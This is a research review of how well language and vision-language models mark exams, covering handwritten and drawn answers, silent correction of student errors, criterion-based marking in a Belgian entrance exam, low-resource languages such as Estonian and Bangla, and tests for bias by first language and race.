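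Averaging repeated runs can't remove an error that occurs in every run, just as averaging different models can't remove an error they share. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), averaging repeated essay marks made them more stable but not more accurate. Two of the models agreed equally well with people on which essays were better, but their scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), models scored conversations against a set of criteria. Each model's agreement with itself, corrected for chance, was between 0.89 and 0.97, while agreement with people was between 0.56 and 0.75.

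The most repeatable marks in these experiments may also be the least accurate. With the strict instruction, Llama-3.1-8B gave all 570 computer vision students zero. Habibullah and colleagues later reran the same instruction, and the average error was 26.04 both times.

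## Tests on handwriting and diagrams

Most of the tests so far gave the model typed text or code. On a handwritten paper, a model can look in the wrong place or misread what is there before it starts judging the answer.

A vision-language model cuts the scanned page into small squares called patches, often 14 pixels wide, and turns each into a list of numbers. It processes these lists alongside the words of the prompt. McGinness (2026), in *Bounding Boxes to Improve Small Language Model Performance on Vision-Based Grading Tasks*, explains that the number of patches grows with the area of the image, so a double page of A3 can use thousands of tokens.

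Shrinking the page reduces computation but loses detail. In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education*, Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) converted exam answers to images at 200 dots per inch, joined the pages of each answer into one tall image, and reduced its longer side to 1,280 pixels, or 768 for one of their models. For two A4 pages, 1,280 pixels is a little over a quarter of the original height. A letter 3 mm high would shrink from 24 pixels to about 6, so one image patch could cover two letters side by side.

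To grade a handwritten or drawn answer, a model has to find it on the page, ignoring other questions and crossed-out work, and then read any writing. If there is a drawing, the model also has to work out its structure, such as which parts of a circuit connect or where the line on a graph turns. Then it has to grade the answer against the rubric. Many systems do all these steps in a single model call, so a wrong mark could come from any of them. The most informative tests therefore isolate one step.

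### Finding the answer

At Offenburg University in Germany, students work out problems on paper and enter each result as a capital letter in a printed table. Grabowski (*Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading*, 2026) compared ways of reading 3,141 of these answers from 61 exams. An older image detector trained for the task read 90.9% correctly. It often failed when a student had crossed out one letter and written another in the same cell, or had written a letter above the table instead of in it. In one case, a letter above the third column shifted every later answer by one place. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a general vision-language model, read 97.6% correctly from the page alone.

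Cropping the image makes it easier for a model to find the answer. McGinness tested this on 126 handwritten answers from the 2025 Australian Physics Olympiad to a question about which force speeds up and slows down a person walking. The answer is "friction", so the marking took almost no judgement. McGinness gave eight open models either the full A3 double page, which included a large diagram of a snail, or only the area around the answer. When the models were told to give only the mark, cropping raised average accuracy from 73% to 84% and cut the computing per answer by more than half.

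The benefit of cropping varied a lot between models. Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 66% to 90%, while the largest model, Qwen2.5-VL 72B, scored 94% with or without cropping. Gemma 3 4B reached only 56% even with the cropped image, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, since cropping can remove distractions but can't make up for a model's poor reading.

Cropping can also leave out a student's answer. A student who runs out of room may cross everything out and continue in the margin or on another sheet, which the software does not process. A blank or crossed-out box would then earn zero. Exam bodies that crop should therefore have a person check the whole page whenever the mark is unexpectedly low.

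### Reading what the student wrote

*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) describes a calculus quiz in which a student wrote that 3 + 2 = 6. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini transcribe the page three times, and in the third transcript the model silently corrected the mistake. Anyone marking from that transcript would have given credit for a step the student got wrong. Adding an instruction not to correct errors solved the problem on this page, but the researchers note that such corrections can't be eliminated entirely.

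Models sometimes make such corrections even when they can read the writing. *DiploMat* (2026), a test of how models transcribe handwritten arithmetic, gives the example of a student who has written 37 × 9 = 533, when the product is 333. A model that corrects the answer when transcribing the page can still read the wrong digit from the same image when asked only about that digit. The surrounding calculation seems to override what the model can otherwise read. This is useful when the student's work is correct, because the arithmetic can settle a smudged digit, but when the work contains mistakes it removes the evidence the marker needs. The effect was less consistent under simulated scanning damage, where seven of ten models met the study's criterion for it, one short of the required eight.

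Showing the model the right answer can make it accept more wrong ones. Grabowski ran every model twice, the second time with the expected letters in the prompt. With this hint, the number of correct answers that Flash-Lite scored as wrong fell from 52 to 14, and its overall accuracy rose to 98.4%. But other models began to read the expected letter where the student had written something else. Grok 4.3 accepted one wrong answer without the hint and 193 with it, about a quarter of all the wrong answers. For GPT-5.2, the number rose from 5 to 80. Grabowski tested only single letters, but a rubric or model solution might have the same effect on a page of working.

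Grabowski recommends Flash-Lite with the hint, because an undeserved mark does the student no harm. With the hint, 3 of the 61 exams would get a worse grade than they deserved under a sample grading scale, compared with 12 without it. Grabowski expects the affected students to notice and complain. The recommendation is reasonable for a pass-or-fail course exam. When candidates compete for a fixed number of places, however, one student's undeserved mark can take a place from another, and the student who received the mark will not complain about it.

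Poor photographs cause more ordinary errors. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026) traces many misreadings to blurred images, often because students had photographed a tablet screen, and others to sideways pages. From one rotated page, the model produced a correct answer that the student hadn't given. Even the teaching staff found some of the blurred work ambiguous. Letting students upload their tablet files directly, and rejecting blurred photos while students can still retake them, would prevent some of these errors.

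### Transcribing first or marking the image

If a separate program transcribes the handwriting first, a person can check the transcript against the page, and any language model can do the marking. But every misreading carries over into the marking, and the transcript can leave out diagrams, the layout of the working and crossed-out work. A model that marks the image directly receives all of this, but leaves no record of how it read the page unless prompted to write one.

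In *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence*, Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk (2024) tested four grading procedures on the work of 252 students and found that transcribing the handwriting was the greatest challenge. Marks for hand-drawn diagrams were less reliable than marks for mathematical derivations because it was difficult to separate the essential details from the rest. In *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*, Cvengros and Kortemeyer (2025) gave the model the rubric and images of the exam pages instead of a transcript. Its marks agreed closely with human marks on written explanations and reaction equations but less well on calculations and drawings, so drawings remained difficult even without a transcript.

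These two studies used different exams and models, so they can't show which design is more accurate. Tonmoy and colleagues chose direct marking because transcripts leave out information, but they didn't measure how much difference that choice made. Until someone tests both designs on the same scripts, an exam body could mark from the image and also store a literal transcript, which would let a person spot silent corrections.

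### Judging hand-drawn answers

*SketchJudge* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on grading drawings only. The dataset has 1,015 hand-drawn answers to 300 questions that asked for geometric constructions, physics diagrams, charts or flowcharts. Each model saw the question, a correct reference drawing and the student's drawing, and had to decide whether the student's drawing was correct, ignoring shaky lines and other small imperfections. The table shows some of the results.

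| Marker | Right decisions | Correct drawings rejected | Wrong drawings accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three non-expert people | 83.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 20% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7% | 26% | 19% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.0% | 17% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 53.8% | almost 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.4% | 7% | 81% |
| Random choice | 50.0% | 50% | 50% |

The people judged only 160 of the drawings, so their score has a margin of error of roughly 3 to 6 points, and their lead over GPT-5 could be partly due to chance. They weren't experts, so trained examiners would probably do better. The bottom two models have almost the same score, but Qwen2.5-VL 3B rejected nearly all the drawings it graded, while Gemma 3 4B accepted most of them.

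GPT-5 wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted drawings at similar rates overall, but it was stricter with flowcharts than with charts. It rejected 36% of correct flowcharts and 6% of correct charts, and accepted 6% of wrong flowcharts and 27% of wrong charts. Adding or subtracting a constant would therefore not correct its marks on an exam with both. The harm also depends on how many students get the drawing right. If 800 of 1,000 students did, and GPT-5 made errors at its overall rates, it would deny credit to about 160 of them and give credit to about 46 of the 200 who got it wrong.

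Untidy drawing explains little of this. GPT-5 made the right decision on 78.2% of the drawings made on paper and 79.1% of those made with a stylus or other digital tools. Models have more trouble recognising what a drawing means. One student drew a bar chart with evenly spaced marks on the vertical axis but labelled one of them 50 instead of 40, which distorted the scale. Qwen2.5-VL 72B accepted the chart. Across all the models, the wrong type of chart or a faulty connection in a physics diagram was much easier to identify than a scale error or a flawed plan for a construction.

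The models also rejected correct drawings more often when they differed from the reference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 89% of the correct drawings that closely followed the reference but only 60% of those that solved the problem another way. For GPT-5, the figures were 82% and 74%. Removing the reference reduced GPT-5's overall accuracy to 70.1%. An examiner could instead supply several valid solutions, though Su and colleagues didn't test this.

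Asking for step-by-step reasoning made all three models in that test less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 35% of correct drawings, up from 26%. Su and colleagues suggest that an early misreading of the drawing carries through the later steps. McGinness also found no general benefit from step-by-step reasoning when models had to read handwriting, though it helped one of the eight models.

The test is a limited guide to real exams. Only 18 people made the drawings, more than half of the drawings were wrong, and the models gave no partial marks. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

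### Work that contains mistakes

DrawEduMath is a collection of 2,030 images of schoolchildren's handwritten and hand-drawn answers to mathematics problems, with descriptions by teachers. Baral and colleagues released it in 2025 and found that models did worst on questions about whether the work was correct. Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, followed 11 models over the next year. The models answered questions about each image, such as how many squares the student had drawn, but didn't award marks. Three language models compared these replies with the teachers' answers.

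All 11 models described students' work less accurately when it contained errors. The gap remained when Lucy and colleagues compared answers to the same problem, ranging from 6 percentage points for GPT-5 to 10 for Llama 4 Scout. They made this comparison in case the gap arose because the hardest problems to read were also the ones students most often got wrong.

Students who make mistakes might also write less neatly or send worse photographs. To test this, the lead author redrew 336 answers on a clean digital canvas, keeping the content and layout. The redrawing generally helped the four models, but it didn't eliminate the gap. The gap fell from 5.5 points to 4.3 for GPT-5 and from 10.0 to 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but rose from 8.9 to 9.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Untidiness may therefore account for part of the gap in some models.

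A more likely explanation is that the models base their descriptions partly on what a correct answer would look like. In one example, a student drew 12 squares to represent cups of red paint, but the model reported 9, the number in a correct solution. Lucy and colleagues checked the models' wrong descriptions of faulty work for this pattern, using problems for which they had at least two correct answers to compare. Between 29% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 35% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of those wrong descriptions matched what most of the correct answers showed. Some matches will be coincidence, particularly when the question has few plausible answers. Even so, the result is consistent with the silently corrected arithmetic, and it means a model can score well on correct work partly by guessing from the problem.

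Models still struggled to judge whether work was correct when they had help reading it. A teacher's description of the work improved their answers, and a description the model had written itself helped almost as much. Even with either description, the models did worse on questions about correctness than they did on other kinds of question without help. On yes/no questions about whether part of the work was correct, some models did little better than chance. Some overlooked errors, while others reported errors that weren't there.

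This harms weaker students most because more of their work contains mistakes. In a practice quiz, a model that reads the expected answer in place of the student's will praise the work and leave the mistake uncorrected. In an exam, the same misreading would give the student an undeserved mark. But about two-thirds of the wrong descriptions did not match correct work, and these could lower a student's mark as easily as raise it.

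Partial credit makes the problem worse. A fully correct answer often matches the rubric closely and needs little interpretation, but a weak student may earn most of their marks from partly correct answers, where the marker has to identify which steps were sound. This is consistent with the thermodynamics exam, where Kortemeyer and colleagues found that the system could reliably identify exams that deserved to pass, but people still had to mark the failing ones. Lucy and colleagues didn't measure marks, so the size of the effect on exam results is unknown.

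### An entrance exam in mathematics

*Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Pierre Schaus and Benoît Ronval, November 2026) reports much better results. The study used 1,752 handwritten papers from the June 2026 entrance exam for civil engineering at UCLouvain in Belgium. Teams of four to seven people had already marked each subject. The table compares their marks with those from Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the last column gives the average error of GLM 5.3 Flash, an open model.

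| Subject | Papers | Correlation with human marks | Average error, share of scale | Signed error, share of scale | Same side of the pass mark | Average error, GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 435 | 0.966 | 4.7% | −2.7% | 92.0% | 6.0% |
| Calculus | 437 | 0.944 | 5.6% | +1.1% | 89.0% | 11.8% |
| Algebra | 438 | 0.940 | 6.0% | −0.4% | 88.6% | 9.5% |
| Trigonometry | 442 | 0.919 | 7.1% | −3.4% | 85.3% | 12.8% |

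Despite the high correlations, Gemini and the human markers disagreed about whether about 200 of the 1,752 papers had reached the pass mark, which was half the available marks. Nearly all of these papers were close to the pass mark. When Schaus and Ronval examined the largest disagreements, they also found human marking errors, including several cases where a marker had clicked the wrong box and one of these gave full marks for a blank answer. Students had reported many of the errors that lowered their marks but none that raised them.

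The study doesn't report how much human examiners disagree, so it can't show whether a second examiner would have come closer to the official marks than Gemini did. Schaus also developed Gradaly, the application that ran the marking.

Repeated marking gave similar results. Schaus and Ronval had Gemini mark the geometry papers four times, and two runs differed by an average of 0.58 marks out of 40. But 23 of the 435 students (5.3%) passed in some runs and failed in others.

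It is difficult to compare an average error on a whole paper with the share of right decisions on single drawings, because errors on different questions can cancel. But they cancel only in part. Suppose a paper is worth $W$ marks, and a machine wrongly refuses a share $a$ of the marks a student earned and wrongly awards a share $b$ of the rest. A student who deserves $S$ marks then gets, on average,

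$$(1-a)S + b(W-S)$$

Two students who deserve marks ten apart end up $10(1-a-b)$ marks apart. If $a$ and $b$ were GPT-5's overall error rates on SketchJudge (0.198 and 0.231), the difference would shrink to 5.7 marks. In the entrance exam, a ten-mark difference in the human marks became a difference of 9.2 to 10 marks in Gemini's. Gemini must therefore have made wrong decisions far less often than GPT-5 did on SketchJudge, and its marks had almost none of the compression that Corsi and colleagues found in university assignments.

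### What made the difference

Schaus and Ronval gave the model a cropped image of one question at a time, showing the printed question and the student's answer. They also rewrote the human markers' rubrics, which mixed awards and deductions, as yes/no criteria that only add marks. In their example, an eight-mark trigonometry question has five criteria, and a student whose only mistake is forgetting a negative square root meets four of them and gets six marks. Software adds up the marks, so the model doesn't have to score the answer as a whole. On SketchJudge, by contrast, the model made a single decision about the entire drawing.

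The researchers also tested the wording of the criteria on up to five papers per question before marking the rest. This takes little time, but someone has to do it for every new question, and so few papers may not include every valid method.

Results also depended on the model. Given the same images and criteria, GLM 5.3 Flash had twice Gemini's average error in calculus. It gave students 4.85 marks too many out of 50, often by accepting a step that resembled the right formula but contained an error. In geometry it came much closer to Gemini. Gemini 3.8 Flash is newer than any model in SketchJudge or the DrawEduMath follow-up, so some of the improvement may reflect a year of progress.

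The subject probably helped too, because most steps in a mathematical solution are either right or wrong, and a criterion can state the expected result exactly. Nobody has varied the cropping, criteria, model and subject one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. McGinness's results suggest that a strong model gains little from cropping.

Tonmoy and colleagues also marked criterion by criterion, using smaller open models on 485 undergraduate answers in nine subjects. Their best single model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, had a QWK of 0.60 with the examiner's marks on 291 test criteria. Fine-tuning on about 1,500 of the examiner's other marks raised this to 0.73. The examiner and two other people who marked the same criteria had an average QWK of 0.55 with each other. This doesn't mean the model marks better than they did, because it was fine-tuned on the examiner's marks, while the other two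 people had only the rubric and a reference answer.

The small models were also less consistent. With some randomness switched on, each of the three main models gave different marks across five runs on 50% to 64% of the criteria. In the Belgian geometry exam, all four runs agreed on 97% of the yes/no decisions. The small models chose from a range of marks, so they had more ways to differ. This makes the comparison slightly unfair, but it is also a reason to use yes/no criteria when the rubric allows them.

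### Are drawings still harder?

The geometry papers had the best results, with a correlation of 0.966 and an average error of 4.7%, against 0.940 and 6.0% for algebra. But geometry at this level isn't mainly drawing, and many of the criteria in three of the four questions concern equations, coordinates or exact values. The least repeatable decisions came from the fourth question, where the model had to judge whether a written proof was sufficient. Schaus and Ronval report no separate accuracy for drawings, either in geometry or for the graph that students had to sketch in calculus, so their results don't show whether drawings were graded less accurately than algebra or whether they remain a problem.

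The results for the two questions in Tonmoy and colleagues' test that could include diagrams are no more conclusive. The fine-tuned model had a QWK of 0.78 on the computer networks question and 0.30 on the algorithms question, but its average errors were almost the same, at 0.36 and 0.40 marks per criterion. Most students did well on the algorithms question, and QWK tends to be low when marks vary little.

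Newer models can still give full marks to a drawing that doesn't deserve them. In *Stress Testing a Multimodal Large Language Model Grading Assistant*, Zammel, Soares and colleagues (2026) used a computer to distort correct graphs of motion. One exercise asked for a velocity-time graph of a car that goes forward, stops for a few seconds and then reverses. GPT-5.1 gave 10 out of 10 to a version with unreadable axes and a line broken into disconnected and branching pieces. Its explanation mentioned a flat stretch at zero velocity, but a flat stretch shows only that the velocity is constant, and without a readable axis nobody could tell whether it was zero. Other distorted graphs did lose marks, and the average for the exercise was 8.16.

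GPT-6 Astra marked a second set of graphs, which a program had produced by gradually changing a graph from one exercise into the solution to another. In several examples, it made distinctions that students often miss. On a position-time graph, it gave none of the four marks for stopping because the line rose to a peak and then fell, whereas a car that stops for a few seconds would produce a flat section.

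GPT-6 Astra's partial marks were harder to justify. The rubric required a curvature above 0.05, a threshold the researchers had included only so that the model would ignore small wobbles in the line. They hadn't explained this or given a scale. On one graph without numbers on the axes, the model wrote that it couldn't determine the curvature, then awarded 2.5 of the 3 marks. Requiring only that the line bend upward at the start would have avoided the problem.

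Zammel and colleagues selected their examples for close inspection and had no human marks, so the study doesn't give an error rate. In an informal follow-up, they asked GPT-6 Astra to review the full marks for the broken graph. Its response mentioned the missing zero line, but not the disconnected pieces until the researchers pointed them out. They recommend that instructors check full-mark answers too. A system that sends only low or doubtful marks to a person would skip this check.

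## Tests across languages and groups of students

Typed answers spare the model from reading handwriting, but it still has to understand the student's language. Models learn mostly from English text, so results from English exams may not hold for exams in other languages. Even within one language, a model that is accurate on average can mark some groups of students too low.

### Why a small language can be harder to mark

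A low-resource language has little digital text and few language tools. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (Belay, Nahin and colleagues, 2026) compares ten African languages with English in large collections of training text. One collection has 1.8 billion English documents, and some of the African languages have less than 0.01% of the English total, which would be under 180,000 documents.

Models split text in languages such as Estonian into smaller pieces than English text. Developers give common strings of letters their own tokens, and most of those strings come from English. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) needed about 510 tokens for an average Estonian essay with a nominal length of 200 words. That is about 2.5 tokens per word if students kept to that length, compared with about 1.3 in ordinary English.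 Part of the difference comes from Estonian grammar, which uses word endings where English uses separate words. Hardy expects similar trouble with young children's phonetic spelling in English. Splitting words into more tokens makes marking more expensive, but the token counts don't measure how much it reduces accuracy.

An exam body may lack the marked answers it needs to test an AI grader in a particular language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) searched the titles and abstracts in a large archive of language-technology papers. It found 650 that mentioned language models as judges, but only 49 of them also used a term such as "low-resource" or "multilingual", and 33 of those fitted the review. The true number is probably higher, because the search would have missed papers that only named their language. Many of the 33 studies relied on a single judge model and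 trusted its verdicts with little human checking. Most used models to judge the output of other software, not students' work.

Exam bodies must also choose a language for the prompt. Karjus and colleagues wrote the instructions in English but kept the official rubric in Estonian. They also kept Estonian terms that have no exact English equivalent, such as *kirjand*, the name of the essay type. They didn't test other combinations of languages.

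How much these differences matter depends on what the exam tests. To mark a history answer in Bangla, a model has to understand the language well enough to judge the facts, but it can ignore spelling mistakes. In an Estonian language exam, spelling and word endings earn marks, so a model that corrects errors as it reads will be too generous. Models have seen plenty of English, so with an English essay by a Japanese speaker, the risk is instead that the model penalises an unfamiliar style that the rubric doesn't mention. Good results on one of these tasks are therefore weak evidence that a model will grade the others well.

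### The Estonian essay exam

Estonian has about 900,000 native speakers, and Estonia plans to move its basic-school leaving exam to computers in 2027. Karjus and colleagues tested AI models on essays from a national trial in spring 2024, 781 by ninth-graders and 764 by twelfth-graders. Two assessors had marked each essay, and the average of their marks served as the reference. The rubric has nine categories worth 0 to 3 marks each: title and introduction, use of sources, argumentation, conclusion, vocabulary, syntax, spelling and word forms, punctuation, and structure and formatting. The models marked one category at a time, without marked examples. The table shows the results for the total out of 27.

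| Year and model | Signed error | Average error | Total within the human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9th, GPT-4o | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% |
| 9th, o4-mini | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| 9th, GPT-4.1 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% |
| 9th, Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% |
| 9th, Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
| 12th, Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| 12th, GPT-4.1 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |
| 12th, GPT-4.1, told not to be lenient | +4.27 | 4.69 | 39% |

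The paper concludes that the models always stayed within the range of human marks, but the last column contradicts this. The range is also generous, because its lower end is the sum of the lower of the two assessors' marks in each category, and its upper end is the sum of the higher ones. If both assessors gave a total of 14 but differed by one mark in six categories, three in each direction, the range would run from 11 to 17.

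The comparison by category is much stricter for the models because it measures how far each assessor was from the average of the two, which includes the assessor's own mark. If errors are independent, a machine exactly as accurate as one assessor would appear about 1.7 times as far from that average as the assessors do. The models could also give only whole marks, while the average often ended in a half. For vocabulary, the models still came close to the human figure, which is a good result. The evidence supports near-human marking in some categories, and it is stronger for the ninth grade than for the twelfth.

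GPT-4.1's leniency nearly tripled between the two exams, although the rubrics were very similar. Almost all of its error on the twelfth-grade exam came from scoring too high, so subtracting a constant from its scores would probably have helped more than the instruction not to be lenient did.

Karjus and colleagues also trained older kinds of software on the human marks for the five language categories. These programs used up to 108 features, including counts from Estonian spelling and grammar correctors. They matched or beat the language models, most clearly on punctuation, spelling and formatting. Part of their advantage came from being able to predict fractions of a mark. Even so, the result suggests that a small country with a good spelling corrector should use it to count errors and use a language model to grade the argument.

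The human marks were not fully reliable. In the official twelfth-grade exam of 2024, 8.5% of 7,672 essays needed a third assessor because the first two differed by more than 30%, and 60% of 96 appeals led to a higher mark. In the trial, some students didn't take the task seriously and wrote only a few words or a poem. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better. Nobody marked comparable English essays with the same rubric, so the study can't show how much of the error was due to the language.

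### Marking knowledge in Bangla

*Semantic Grading of Written Answers in Low-Resource Language Bangla* tested AI grading of answers about school knowledge, where language errors matter less. Twenty teachers gave marks out of 10 to 259 answers, with one teacher marking each answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had a rank correlation of 0.904 with the teachers and an average error of 1.17 marks. Fine-tuning improved the correlation to 0.936 and the error to 0.73, better than GPT-5.2 (0.902 and 1.11) or Claude Sonnet 4 (0.919 and 0.90). A school with one good graphics card could run the tuned model.

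However, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote all of these answers, not students. It was told to write a good, a partly correct, a plausible but wrong and a bad answer to each question. Such clear differences in quality make the answers easy to rank, as with the physics plots in Yeadon and colleagues' test. The answers also lack the spelling and phrasing of real pupils. Nearly a third of the full dataset is in English, and the published results combine both languages. Only one teacher marked each answer, so there is no measure of how much teachers disagree to compare the models against. The study shows that fine-tuning can help a small model, but not how well any model would mark a real Bangla exam.

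### The same content in 23 languages

To isolate the effect of language, researchers have to present the same content in several languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, using chatbot-style instructions and replies, not exam answers, in English and in professional translations into 22 other languages. Four prompted models rated the replies from 1 to 5.

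Average ratings differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages, and lower-resource languages tended to get higher ratings. Hindi and Hebrew ranked near the top, and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. GPT-4.1-mini showed gaps of 0.55 and 0.63 on two parts of the material. Zhou and colleagues found that models tended to give higher scores when they were less certain about the text, but uncertainty didn't explain the whole effect.

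A shift of half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 is an eighth of the scale, which would be 5 marks on a 40-mark exam offered in two languages. Results may differ for real exam answers, and because Zhou and colleagues translated the rubric along with the replies, the rubric could have caused some of the shift. An exam body can check by having translators put a few hundred real answers into the other language, then marking both versions twice, once with the rubric in each language.

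Ranking measures would miss this problem, because the models were generally very good at picking the better of two replies within each language. Checking whether several models agree doesn't help much either. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, three model judges all agreed on 97.0% of short answers written by other models in Kiswahili and 92.1% in English, but this doesn't show that they marked Kiswahili more accurately. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that yes/no verdicts were more consistent across languages than grades, which is another reason to split a rubric into yes/no criteria where possible.

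### How a test for group bias works

One group of students may get higher average marks than another because it wrote better answers, so a difference in averages is not in itself evidence of bias. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* follows professional standards under which a test is unfair if it helps or harms people because of something irrelevant to what it is meant to measure. Researchers therefore need to compare the marks given to answers of equal quality.

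The most common method uses the human mark to define equal quality. Let $M$ be the machine's mark, $H$ the human mark, and $G$ equal to 1 for students in the group and 0 for everyone else. A regression then estimates

$$M = a + bH + cG + \text{error}$$

The number $c$ is how many more marks the machine gives to members of the group than to other students with the same human mark. If $b$ is below 1, the machine compresses the marks. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) describes two simpler tests that don't match students by human mark. One checks whether the gap between machine and human marks differs by group. The other checks whether the squared gap differs, which would mean that the machine is less accurate for some groups.

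Compression can look like group bias in the simpler tests. Suppose $b$ is 0.6 and $c$ is 0, so the machine treats students with the same human mark alike. A group whose human marks are half a mark higher on average would still lose 0.2 marks more than the others.

In an ETS study of about 13,000 essays, GPT-4o marked Asian American students down more than other groups, according to The Hechinger Report. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports that these students still received the highest average marks from GPT-4o. Human markers gave the top mark of 6 to 732 essays, while GPT-4o gave it to three. This may explain part of the gap, since Asian American students wrote the strongest essays on average and so had the most to lose when top marks were rare. The published averages don't show how much of the gap it explains. Comparing essays with the same human mark would give a better idea, though strong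 students would be harmed whatever the comparison showed.

Another method is to submit the same answer several times and change only the prompt's description of the student. Any consistent difference in marks must then come from that description, and researchers don't need human marks for comparison. However, this method doesn't measure how the machine treats the group's actual writing. Researchers can test that by rewriting an answer in another style while keeping the content.

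### Writers with different first languages

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, used 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages. A version of Gemma 3 fine-tuned on 480 other essays marked them. The public data give only a low, medium or high band for each essay, so Gayed compared the model's marks within each band.

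Speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish got higher marks than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean in every band. The gap was largest for writers near a boundary between bands. The model put 48% of high-band essays by Japanese speakers in a lower band, but only 14% of those by German speakers. The number of training essays from each group didn't explain the gap. Korean and Spanish speakers had contributed almost the same number, yet the model marked Korean speakers low and Spanish speakers slightly high.

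Gayed gives two possible explanations, and both may be true. The model may react to features of writing that the rubric doesn't cover, or the European writers may have been better than the others within each band. Each band covers several marks, and a stronger group will have more essays near the top of it. Error in the human marks adds to this difference, because an essay in the high band is more likely to be there because it was marked too high if its writer is from a weaker group.

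We can roughly estimate how much these two effects could explain by assuming that the human marks in each group of languages follow a bell curve that fits the band counts, and that 80% of the variation in those marks is real.

| Human band | Observed gap in favour of European languages, in marks out of 5 | Gap expected from a perfectly accurate machine |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.17 |
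| High | 0.30 | 0.27 |

If only 70% of the variation is real, the expected gaps rise to 0.16, 0.21 and 0.29. On these figures, the gap in the high band could arise without any bias, but about a third to a half of the gap in the medium band remains unexplained. The study is therefore reasonable evidence of some bias, but the raw gaps overstate it. ETS's original marks would remove the problem of wide bands, but they are not public.

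GPT-4o can often tell that a writer isn't a native speaker. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) used a set of over 25,000 essays on 15 topics. When the model guessed a writer's first-language background, it was right 75% to 87% of the time. On some topics, its marking errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had identified them correctly. This doesn't prove that recognising them caused the larger errors, since the most recognisable essays may also have the most unusual English, which could make them harder to mark.

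Retraining can reduce such bias. *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports that two fine-tuned encoder models scored essays by strong second-language writers too low. Training on matched pairs of essays reduced the bias by 39.9% and improved QWK.

*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) found no bias by gender or language background in its main tests on French certification essays. Among essays on which human markers had agreed poorly, however, language background explained up to 20% of the variation in one model's squared errors. The paper calls this small, but 20% is a lot for a characteristic that should explain nothing. The paper found no bias in a separate set of essays.

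The effect of writing style also depends on the subject. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the style of answers while keeping their content the same. Informal and non-native phrasing lowered marks mainly in essays and far less in mathematics and programming. This is somewhat reassuring for subjects with clear right answers, but in an essay on history or biology, a student could lose marks for language that the rubric doesn't assess.

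### Race, dialect and disability

In Hardy's best-known example, ChatGPT graded the same third-grade essay twice, with only the word "White" changed to "Black" in the description of the student. The essay got 1 mark out of 2 with "White" and 0 with "Black". The feedback also changed, from "several" spelling and grammar errors to "numerous" ones.

The example shows what a biased grader would look like to a teacher who asks once and trusts the reply, but not how often this happens. Models can give different marks to the same answer even when the prompt doesn't change, and Hardy shows only one reply for each label. If the essay was on the boundary and got 0 or 1 equally often whatever the label, a single pair of replies would favour the "White" label 25% of the time by chance. Hardy writes in the summary that models "demonstrate racial discrimination", but acknowledges in the main text that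 the study can't measure harmful bias against students.

Measuring a rate would take many essays. Suppose researchers submitted 500 essays with each label, and random variation changed the mark on 100 of them. Without bias, the "White" label would get the higher mark in about 50 of those 100, and the number would rarely fall outside 40 to 60 by chance. Repeating the test with several essay topics and models would show how widely the result applies.

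The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Study Finds AI Models Are Less Likely to Give Constructive Criticism* describes an experiment on a suitable scale that measured feedback rather than marks. Four models commented on 600 middle-school essays, first with no information about the writer and then 12 more times with details such as race, gender, motivation or a learning disability. Essays labelled as written by Black students got more praise, while those labelled as written by Hispanic students got more corrections to their English. Labels can change what models write about the same work. More praise doesn't necessarily mean a higher mark, but a student who gets less criticism may learn less.

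An exam body can avoid this kind of bias by not telling the model who the student is. This includes removing names, since *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) cites evidence that a name alone can trigger bias. The writing may still contain clues to the student's identity, although *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts*, by Badola, Zhang and Li, reports that models struggled to infer race from essays. A model can also penalise a way of writing without identifying the group that uses it.

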